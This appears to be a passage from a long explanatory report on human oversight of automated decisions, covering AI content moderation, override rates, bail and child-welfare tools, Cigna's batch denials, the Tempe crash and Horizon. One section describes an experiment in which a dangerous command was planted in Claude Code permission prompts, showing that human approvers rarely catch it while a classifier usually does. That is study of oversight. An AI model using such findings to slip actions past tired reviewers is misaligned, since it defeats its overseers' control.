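TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026. The company says automated detection accounted for more than 97% of the removals (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). TikTok removed the rest, up to about 5.6 million videos, some other way. Lynda Ouazar, a former moderator, says that people protect the public from what the software misses. The 97% figure doesn't measure how much the software misses, because it covers only videos that TikTok removed. It also doesn't measure how many of the removals were wrong.

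TikTok has repeatedly cut moderation and related jobs. It laid off staff in Singapore and Indonesia in February 2025, and that August it announced plans to cut hundreds of moderators in London. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) reports another round in Singapore in July 2026 and cites media reports of cuts in Malaysia, Indonesia and elsewhere in Europe. By August 2026, TikTok was offering staff in Dublin redundancy agreements that included a month's pay for each year of service. It planned to create 320 new posts there, but about 300 workers would go overall, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026).

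Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reports that TikTok and Meta were relocating part of their moderation as well as turning to AI. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter on misinformation from Australia's RMIT University, notes that TikTok mentioned "business partnerships" along with new technology in its plans for Dublin, which could mean more outsourcing. This fits Gray and Suri's view that the work can continue while the people who do it lose their jobs.

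Elton reports that TikTok moderators who lost their jobs are challenging the cuts. In Barcelona, the union FIST asked a court on September 15, 2026 to cancel 2,062 layoffs at Telus International, a Canadian contractor that had moderated content for Meta. Telus made the cuts in 2025, before Meta announced its new AI plan. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that the larger unions had agreed to the redundancy package. FIST calls the layoffs retaliation, since more than half of the affected workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin.

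Telus says it cut the jobs because its contract with Meta ended. If FIST is right, those layoffs are poor evidence that AI can do the work. Even if Telus is right, Meta could have ended the contract because of cost or because it decided in January 2025 to police fewer minor violations.

Moderators have also lost their jobs when no better software was ready to replace them. Blackwell recalls that Elon Musk halved Twitter's workforce after buying the company in October 2022, and that the cuts included nearly a third of the trust and safety team. In the following weeks, the average proportion of hate speech on the site quadrupled. Musk also restored more than 6,000 banned accounts, so the staff cuts may not have caused all of the increase.

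### Lost judgment or better enforcement

Critics of the cuts argue that Meta and TikTok removed human judgment they still needed. Accounts from Meta's staff support this, as does the Reddit study, in which people often restored what bots had removed and language models did worse on disputed cases. Staff also told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of how well the AI performed, which Meta disputes. But people who complain to a newspaper mostly describe failures, and they may fear for their own jobs. None of them gave a count of mistakes to compare with the tens of millions Meta was making each quarter before the AI plan.

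The opposing case is that AI does the same task better and spares people a harmful job. RMIT's newsletter mentions one company where 140 former moderators were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. A former Facebook moderator explained that moderators can't scroll past a disturbing video as a casual viewer can, because they have to watch it to the end to determine exactly where it breaks the rules. A program can do this without being harmed. Meta's new systems also cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and no contractor could easily hire moderators for all of them.

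The benefit to workers depends on which cases people still have to review. Stenzel and colleagues note that these tend to be the most complex and distressing. Automation could therefore reduce the number of moderators but make the job worse for those who remain. Meta says it wants AI to take on repetitive reviews of graphic content, which would reverse that pattern if it happens. Existing protections don't fully solve the problem, since some moderators of child abuse material told researchers that technical measures to reduce their exposure hindered their work. Losing the job spares moderators further harm from the work, but it also takes away their income and doesn't cure the post-traumatic stress disorder that some already have.

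Meta's average and its employees' complaints can both be right. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 80 on routine posts and 20 on satire or posts in less common languages such as Amharic. If AI cuts the routine mistakes to 60 but raises the others to 27, the total falls 13%, to 87. People who post satire or write in those languages would still be worse off because more of the mistakes would affect their posts.

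On routine posts, the evidence favors AI. Auditing had already reduced much of that work to predicting a verdict, and language models are good at that. Losing human judgment is more likely to matter for unusual posts and for noticing when a rule no longer fits what people post. A moderator who keeps seeing the same harmless joke in the queue can at least mention it to someone. If Meta has disbanded the team that would have listened, the complaint will have no effect, however accurate the software is on average.

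Meta could settle the question by publishing error rates by language and type of content, measured on a random sample that includes posts the AI left alone. The people judging the sample should not know whether a human or an AI made each decision. Counting successful appeals would not be enough, because the number could fall if the AI made fewer mistakes or if users gave up trying to reach anyone.

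### The decisions left to people

Under Meta's plan, people keep some decisions, but most of these were never the contract moderator's to make:

| Decision | Who makes it under Meta's plan |
|---|---|
| What the rules say | Meta's policy experts |
| Whether an AI system is ready for use | Meta's experts, who compare it with experienced reviewers |
| Whether an ordinary post breaks the rules | Increasingly, AI systems |
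| Whether to restore a removed post | Users can still appeal, but Meta does not specify who decides |
| Whether a disabled account stays disabled | A person makes the final decision on appeal |
| Whether to report a user to the police | A person |

The individual cases Meta reserved for people are those where a mistake can seriously harm someone. Wrongly removing a joke does its author little harm, but losing an account can ruin someone's business, and a false report to the police can lead to an arrest. These cases are also much rarer than ordinary posts, so it is cheaper to keep people on them. RMIT's newsletter adds that companies may need a human in the loop for legal and reputational reasons. Bainbridge similarly expected people to stay in high-risk systems because the public wanted them there.

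The employees who had authority over the content rules before the move to AI review kept it. They decide what counts as a violation, and therefore what counts as a mistake by the AI. Meta says its teams monitor each system and can quickly adjust it if problems arise, so they also come closest to having the authority to stop it. Meta plans to strengthen its own specialized staff and use fewer vendors, but moderators who work for contractors in Barcelona or Dublin are not entitled to those jobs.

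If a similar pattern held at the online shop, the refund clerk would stop reviewing ordinary refunds. People would still write the refund policy and decide whether to close a customer's account for fraud. That work would provide fewer jobs, and the shop might give them to people other than the clerk.

The decisions still left to humans may not stay with them either. Meta's announcement does not commit the company to keeping them there. According to heise, Meta trained its language models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, so the reviewers who now settle appeals may be producing training examples for software that will take over that work.

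Bainbridge's concern about inherited skill applies here too. Meta judges its AI systems against its most experienced reviewers, who presumably learned by reviewing many of the ordinary posts that software is now taking over.

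## Override records and blame in deployed decision systems

Nobody outside Meta can check how often its AI reviewers are wrong, because the company keeps the records private. Some other organizations have had to disclose theirs. Researchers obtained the decisions of a child welfare hotline and a bail court. Journalists, judges and accident investigators found out what people could and could not do at an insurance company, in a self-driving test car and at post office counters.

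### What an override rate leaves out

A reviewer's overrides are useful when they fall on the cases where the software is wrong, and her override rate alone doesn't show whether they do. A low rate may be due to good software or to rubber-stamping, and a high rate may be due to good judgment or to overrides that just add noise.

Suppose the refund software proposes 1,000 decisions to pay or refuse, 100 of which are wrong, and the clerk overrides 100 of the 1,000:

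| | Software was right | Software was wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk followed it | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Clerk overrode it | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

On its own, the software would have made 100 mistakes in 1,000 claims. The clerk overrode 100 of its proposals, correcting 60 mistakes and adding 40, so the shop ended up with 80. A colleague with the same 10% override rate who chose claims at random would on average correct 10 mistakes and add 90, leaving the shop with 180.

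Overrides reduce the number of mistakes only if more than half of them fall on wrong proposals, because overriding a right proposal adds a mistake. The threshold changes if some mistakes cost more than others. If wrongly refusing a claim costs a shop $100 in lost business and wrongly paying one costs $20, a clerk should overturn a refusal whenever she sees more than a one-in-six chance that it is wrong, and her overrides can save the shop money even if most of them are mistaken.

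The shop's logs supply the row totals but not the columns.

### Child welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault gave researchers an unusual chance to fill in the columns. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk that the county will later remove a child from home or receive another call about the child. Staff decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate. The tool labeled a call a "mandatory screen-in" when the removal score was 18 or higher, but staff could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

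Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. After the county disclosed the fault, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers had seen with the scores the tool should have shown. The study used 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out calls that the law required the county to investigate. Running this as an experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant showing staff false scores about real children.

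Workers could override a mandatory label by not screening the call in. They did so for 34% of all calls with the label and 43% of those that should not have had it. They were more likely to override the label when it was wrong, but they still screened in 57% of the wrongly labeled calls.

The workers did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The results of the investigations suggest that the workers chose well. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

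The workers need not have noticed that anything was wrong with a score. If they judged a call partly from the records the tool was supposed to use, their decisions would still match the correct score better than the displayed one. But they did take some account of the tool. After it arrived, they screened in 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the overall rate stayed at around 45%. Within that high-risk group, though, the rate was about the same whatever score the worker saw, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the displayed score.

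"Wrong" here means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have produced, often by a small amount. A correctly calculated score could still be wrong about a child.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the workers' success. First, the workers had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's data system, where the values that the tool misread were still correct. Aghion and Tirole's model requires this kind of independent information. Second, the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Nobody knows whether people hired later would do as well, and Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants.

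The tool displayed only a score, not the inputs behind it. If it had listed the inputs, a worker might have spotted a zero where a family had a long history, or she might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. Workers used their authority over cases to compensate for the fault in many of them, which protected some children, but the tool kept producing wrong scores. The researchers do not credit the workers with discovering the fault.

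### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

Overrides can also make outcomes worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided whether defendants waited for trial at home or in jail. The law required them to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests to a minimum. For each defendant, they received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 18% of the recommendations, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

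A defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new offense outside, so nobody learns whether releasing him would have been a mistake. But the court assigned cases to whichever judge was on shift, so all judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released many more of them than others did. By comparing strict and lenient judges, the researchers could estimate how often defendants in a given risk group would have missed court or committed a new offense if a judge had released them all.

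They then compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. This prevents a strict judge from looking skilled just because she jails more people. The method depends on extrapolating from the most lenient judges, but several versions of the calculation gave similar results. Best-case and worst-case assumptions about the jailed defendants would have been almost useless, because under them anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have done worse than the algorithm.

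On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator with only the override log could not have told them apart. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant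 had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on pretrial release.

The two studies don't establish that hotline workers make better reviewers than judges, because they use different standards. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly measured decisions against the score the tool should have shown, while Angelova and colleagues measured them against what defendants went on to do. Some of the hotline workers' overrides might also look bad by the second standard. The judges did have less information, however. They usually decided from the written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, while the hotline workers had spoken to the caller.

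An override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases with and without a recommendation and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

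One version of Albright's paper suggests that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. A judge who releases a dangerous defendant can cite the tool's recommendation as an excuse only if it favored release. If this is right, some judges follow the software to protect themselves, and punishing them for bad overrides but not for following bad recommendations would lower a court's override rate without making its decisions more accurate.

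### Doctors who signed denials in batches at Cigna

The judges had time to read a report, but not all human reviewers do. Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step for some cheaper tests and treatments.

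Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") list set out which procedures the company would pay for with each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing fifty denials took ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

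Nick van Terheyden, a physician, was billed $350 after a Cigna doctor denied coverage for a blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test.

Cigna's doctors had formal authority over each claim, but they didn't see the patient's records, and executives decided what went on the list. When the executives considered adding a nerve test in 2014, they estimated that it would produce 17,800 more denials and save $2.4 million a year. Doctors who read each file would have fallen behind on a monthly scorecard that counted the cases they cleared. Day, another Cigna doctor, who reviewed requests for expensive drugs and surgery, was warned to work faster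 or risk losing her job, according to an account published by PNHP, a group of physicians who campaign for national health insurance.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that the reviews happened after treatment, so they denied payment rather than care.

The reporting does not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A list of this kind could be right most of the time, and then a careful doctor would have changed few decisions. The number of appeals is not a reliable measure of the errors either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Most of these bills were for a few hundred dollars, and former employees said many patients would rather pay than argue.

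Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Some of their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm could make this decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The judge also considered a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the relevant field, to deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm, let alone make the decision.

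At that stage, the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done. Cigna (2025) denies even that PxDx is an "algorithm". Three of the six patients lost their claims about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer swore that the system had not processed their bills, and they had no contrary evidence. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a common difficulty in such lawsuits. A patient can't tell from a denial letter with a doctor's signature how much of the decision the doctor made.

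By August 2026, only two of the patients remained as named plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case could proceed as a class action. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut. A similar suit over an algorithm at UnitedHealth has survived a major challenge (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

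Other states' laws may also forbid this kind of review. Maryland requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when they evaluate a case. Its insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

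The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk, according to Rappler's summary of the investigation. Each time the software reclassified her, it restarted its tracking, so it failed to recognize that she was moving into the car's path.

Uber's developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these functions behaved erratically, so when the software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it only began to slow the car gently. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the software alerted the driver about a second later. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 12 feet in the remaining fifth of a second.

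The driver was not watching the road. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display and had not been using her phones. Fortune (2019) later reported that she had been watching a video on a mobile device. She had been driving for 19 minutes, less than the half hour after which Bainbridge expected attention to fail, so boredom during that trip does not fully explain her lapse. Many uneventful earlier trips may have taught her that she could look away.

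The safety driver could see the road, which was dry and lit by street lamps, and she could take the wheel at any time. But she could not tell from the road that Uber had turned off emergency braking or that the software was having trouble classifying the pedestrian. She had no say over the software's design. She also monitored the car alone, because Uber had cut its test crews to one safety driver less than five months earlier. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

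The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The driver only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she had some control. An attentive driver would have had several seconds to brake. But Uber could have prevented the death without relying on anyone's attention. It told investigators that its revised software would have recognized the woman who died and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

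### Branch operators and the Post Office's Horizon system

Britain's Post Office blamed people who had even less control over the software. Most of its branches are small businesses whose owners, called subpostmasters, run them under contract. From 1999, they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system from Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed that a branch should hold more cash than it did, and the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference. Some paid out of their savings. Around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

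When a subpostmaster counted less money in the till than Horizon showed, she could not tell whether she had made an error, an employee had stolen the money or the software was wrong. In 2019, the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

The subpostmaster also had little power to refuse. The refund clerk can at least press "reject", but Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. To keep trading at the end of each accounting period, she had to accept the figure, and could then pay the money or have the Post Office record it as a debt. She could phone a helpline, but the Post Office ran the helpline and was also demanding the money.

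The Post Office treated its Horizon software as reliable and made the subpostmasters who used it pay for its errors. The subpostmasters were not really overseers, because nobody had asked them to check Horizon or given them the means to.

Whoever controls the records can influence how long the wrong person takes the blame. Elish had public accidents in mind, where misplaced blame may not last long. In Tempe, an independent agency published the car's data within ten weeks, and Uber's part in the death was soon public knowledge. In the Post Office case, misplaced blame lasted for about two decades, probably because there was no single accident to investigate. Each subpostmaster faced a private accusation about her own branch, while the Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself and controlled much of the evidence.

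Accountability has moved slowly up the organization. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) summarizes the first volume of the inquiry's report, on the harm to victims and their compensation. The inquiry's chair found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The Post Office's chair admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters". The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* put the compensation paid so far at more than £1.2 billion, shared among 9,100 people.

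The Post Office inquiry has yet to assign responsibility for most of what happened. In July, Sir Wyn Williams said that the five remaining volumes were still months from completion and that he had begun sending warning letters to those he planned to criticize (*Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, 2026). The police are waiting for the full report before recommending any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

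### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

A rule that requires human review may do more harm than having no rule if reviewers can't reliably catch the software's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that they share two flaws. The policies assume that people can do the job, although most of the evidence suggests they cannot. They also help governments justify using faulty or controversial algorithms, because having a reviewer creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

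Cigna's case illustrates the second flaw, although Cigna is a private company. The doctor's signature made a denial look like a medical judgment and seemed to satisfy the rule that a doctor must decide. Without the signature, Cigna would have had to defend the list itself.

Green would make institutions more responsible for oversight than individual reviewers. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm was appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight worked. The public would then review the agency's justification and approve or reject it.

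Human discretion does sometimes catch errors, and the Allegheny study is the best evidence of this. If the county had acted on the scores automatically, it would have ignored some high-risk families because of a faulty database query. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that such faults are always possible and that designers should help staff find and correct them. The bail study also gives some support for discretion, since a tenth of the judges improved on the algorithm, but the other nine-tenths did worse than it.

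These positions conflict less than they seem to. Green objects to relying on human oversight without evidence that it works, and the Allegheny study is the kind of evidence he asks for. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when nobody has collected such evidence. Green would keep the algorithm out of use until the agency had justified using it. Someone more impressed by the hotline workers would let the agency use it, as long as staff were free to disagree with it. Green's default seems safer where a person has no independent information or only seconds to decide, as at Cigna. It is less attractive where existing human decisions are poor, because delay leaves those in place. The hotline workers had screened calls without a score for years, and after the tool arrived, a larger share of their investigations led to help for the family.

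An agency could collect much of this evidence itself through a blind check of a random sample, the same kind of check that could settle the argument over Meta's AI reviewers. The sample must include cases where the reviewer followed the software. In the refund example, a manager who checked only the clerk's 100 overrides would find the 40 mistakes she added but none of the 40 she missed. The missed mistakes are spread among 900 approvals, so checking 100 approvals would turn up only four or five of them.

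## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

An agency that checks a sample of past decisions has to work out which were wrong. Experimenters avoid this difficulty by planting the errors themselves.

### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before running a command, and the user approves or refuses. In "auto mode", a classifier checks each command instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

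Anthropic, which makes the agent, describes an experiment comparing the two in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

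The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

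People caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. If a company had kept the classifier and added a person to catch what it missed, the two together would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

If people and the classifier had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. They caught only six, which is too few to be plausibly due to chance, so those commands were probably harder for people too. The testers' overall catch rate of 13.6% therefore overstates what they would add as a second check. With only 116 cases, though, their true catch rate on commands the classifier misses could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

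The calculation assumes that adding a classifier would not change how people review commands. They might relax further if they knew software had already screened the commands. But if the classifier passed on only uncertain cases, they would see far fewer prompts and might read them more carefully.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, while those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' drop looks like approval fatigue, a decline in attention after answering many requests that are nearly all harmless, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared, and people who got through 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. Fatigue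 also can't explain most of the misses, since even the early group approved the command about five times out of six.

Rarity may have contributed, since one dangerous command after 50 harmless ones is a rate of about 2%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarizes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when about 2% of cases contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one, decided faster that there was none, and looked at fewer objects.

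The testers also had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and they would have lost nothing by wrecking a test environment. A programmer whose own files are at risk may check more carefully. The company was also testing its own product, and it published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

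Better conditions could narrow the gap considerably, but human review would have to improve a great deal to be useful as a second check. Halving the classifier's 116 misses would have required people to catch 58 of those commands, and they caught 6. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with the experiment because a programmer examining one change she knows is risky has a different task from a tester answering a fifty-first prompt.

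### Checks that could not reveal the defect

The testers could only read a command and decide. In a smaller experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave people the code, a description of what it should do and a way to run their own tests. Thirty-six participants with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two it had a "silent defect", meaning it broke a requirement but still passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

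Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. But in 23 tasks they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or telling the agent to "check" its work, and in five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. They produced evidence of the actual defect in 35 tasks. In five of those they didn't recognize what the evidence meant, and in four they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

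Participants were, on average, only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect than when they had not. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the defect unfixed.

Dissanayake and colleagues therefore separate three things that people often lump together:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants think they evaluated the agent's work.
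- Behavioral oversight is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as inspecting code, rereading requirements or running tests.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

The refund shop can measure perceived oversight by surveying its clerks, and part of their behavioral oversight by logging their clicks. To measure effective oversight, it needs cases whose right answers it already knows.

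A click log could even mislead the shop. Participants who fixed a silent defect averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not, and they spent more of that time not typing. They may have been reading or thinking, but a click log would look the same if they were doing nothing. Eye movements and heart-rate data weren't reliable signals either.

Skill at the underlying work seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This fits Bainbridge's view that supervising a system doesn't replace practice at the task itself.

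A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is suggestive at best. The overall fix rate of 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

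### People and AI compared with either one alone

Researchers compared people, software and the two together well before coding agents became common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 effect sizes from experiments, mostly with non-generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

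Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their 2024 analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and code the studies, and checked small samples of the agents' work themselves. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, people or AI. That deficit was 0.23 in the 2024 analysis. If results follow a bell curve, a deficit of 0.35 puts the average result for people with AI at about the 36th percentile of results for whichever did better alone.

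To find out whether oversight improves the software's decisions, an organization has to test the software alone as well as clerks using it. If it only compares clerks using the software with clerks working alone, it may see a large improvement even if the clerks are making the software's decisions worse, as most of the bail judges did.

These averages do not show how well reviewers catch rare, serious errors. The experiments measured speed, accuracy and creative quality on very different tasks, and only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update include a test of the AI alone. Combinations of people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task. If that association is causal, a clerk may contribute more by handling certain claims herself than by rechecking all the software's work.

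### Professionals who overrode the AI but passed on its bias

Reviewers can disagree with software often and still fail to correct its main fault. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

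The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these "applicants" and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well. Some decided alone, while others had recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality had affected each applicant's grade.

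The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, even when the AI graded that applicant two steps higher. Yet the AI changed whom they favored. Professionals who decided alone favored women, while those with the discriminatory AI favored men. Those with the fair AI showed no gender preference but were still biased by nationality.

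Frequent overrides therefore didn't protect applicants, because the professionals didn't target the biased recommendations. They had no financial reason to, since they were paid for picking good performers and not for fairness, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. The experiment shows what happens when an organization warns its staff about discrimination but rewards them for something else, which is probably common. It is weaker evidence about reviewers whose job is to prevent discrimination.

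In later interviews, 13 of the professionals said they represented their employer's perspective, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted feedback on whether their decisions had been right and clearer advice on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test this.

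Some evidence supports a different remedy, which is to have reviewers take an implicit association test, designed to detect subconscious bias, before they begin. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) had 528 people screen resumes with simulated AI systems that preferred certain races. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, bias fell by 13% when participants took the test first, which would leave most of the bias in place.

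### Feeling responsible when the software narrows the choice

Software can also prevent mistakes by removing the reviewer's bad options. In the simulated drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 participants chose an action each time a drone got into trouble. Some could choose from six actions, while an AI system left others with four, two or one.

Participants left with only one action made better and faster decisions, which is unsurprising because the AI never removed a correct action. They also felt less responsible when the drone crashed, but did not hold the AI's developer more responsible. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two, which still left participants something to decide, neither improved their decisions nor made them feel less responsible.

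Participants given only one option may have been right to feel less responsible, since they had little causal power in Sterz and colleagues' sense. The danger is that an organization adopts such a tool to reduce errors but still names the person using it as the decision-maker. That person would then be a moral crumple zone, and would probably be aware of taking the blame for decisions they barely controlled.

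### Tested remedies for automation bias

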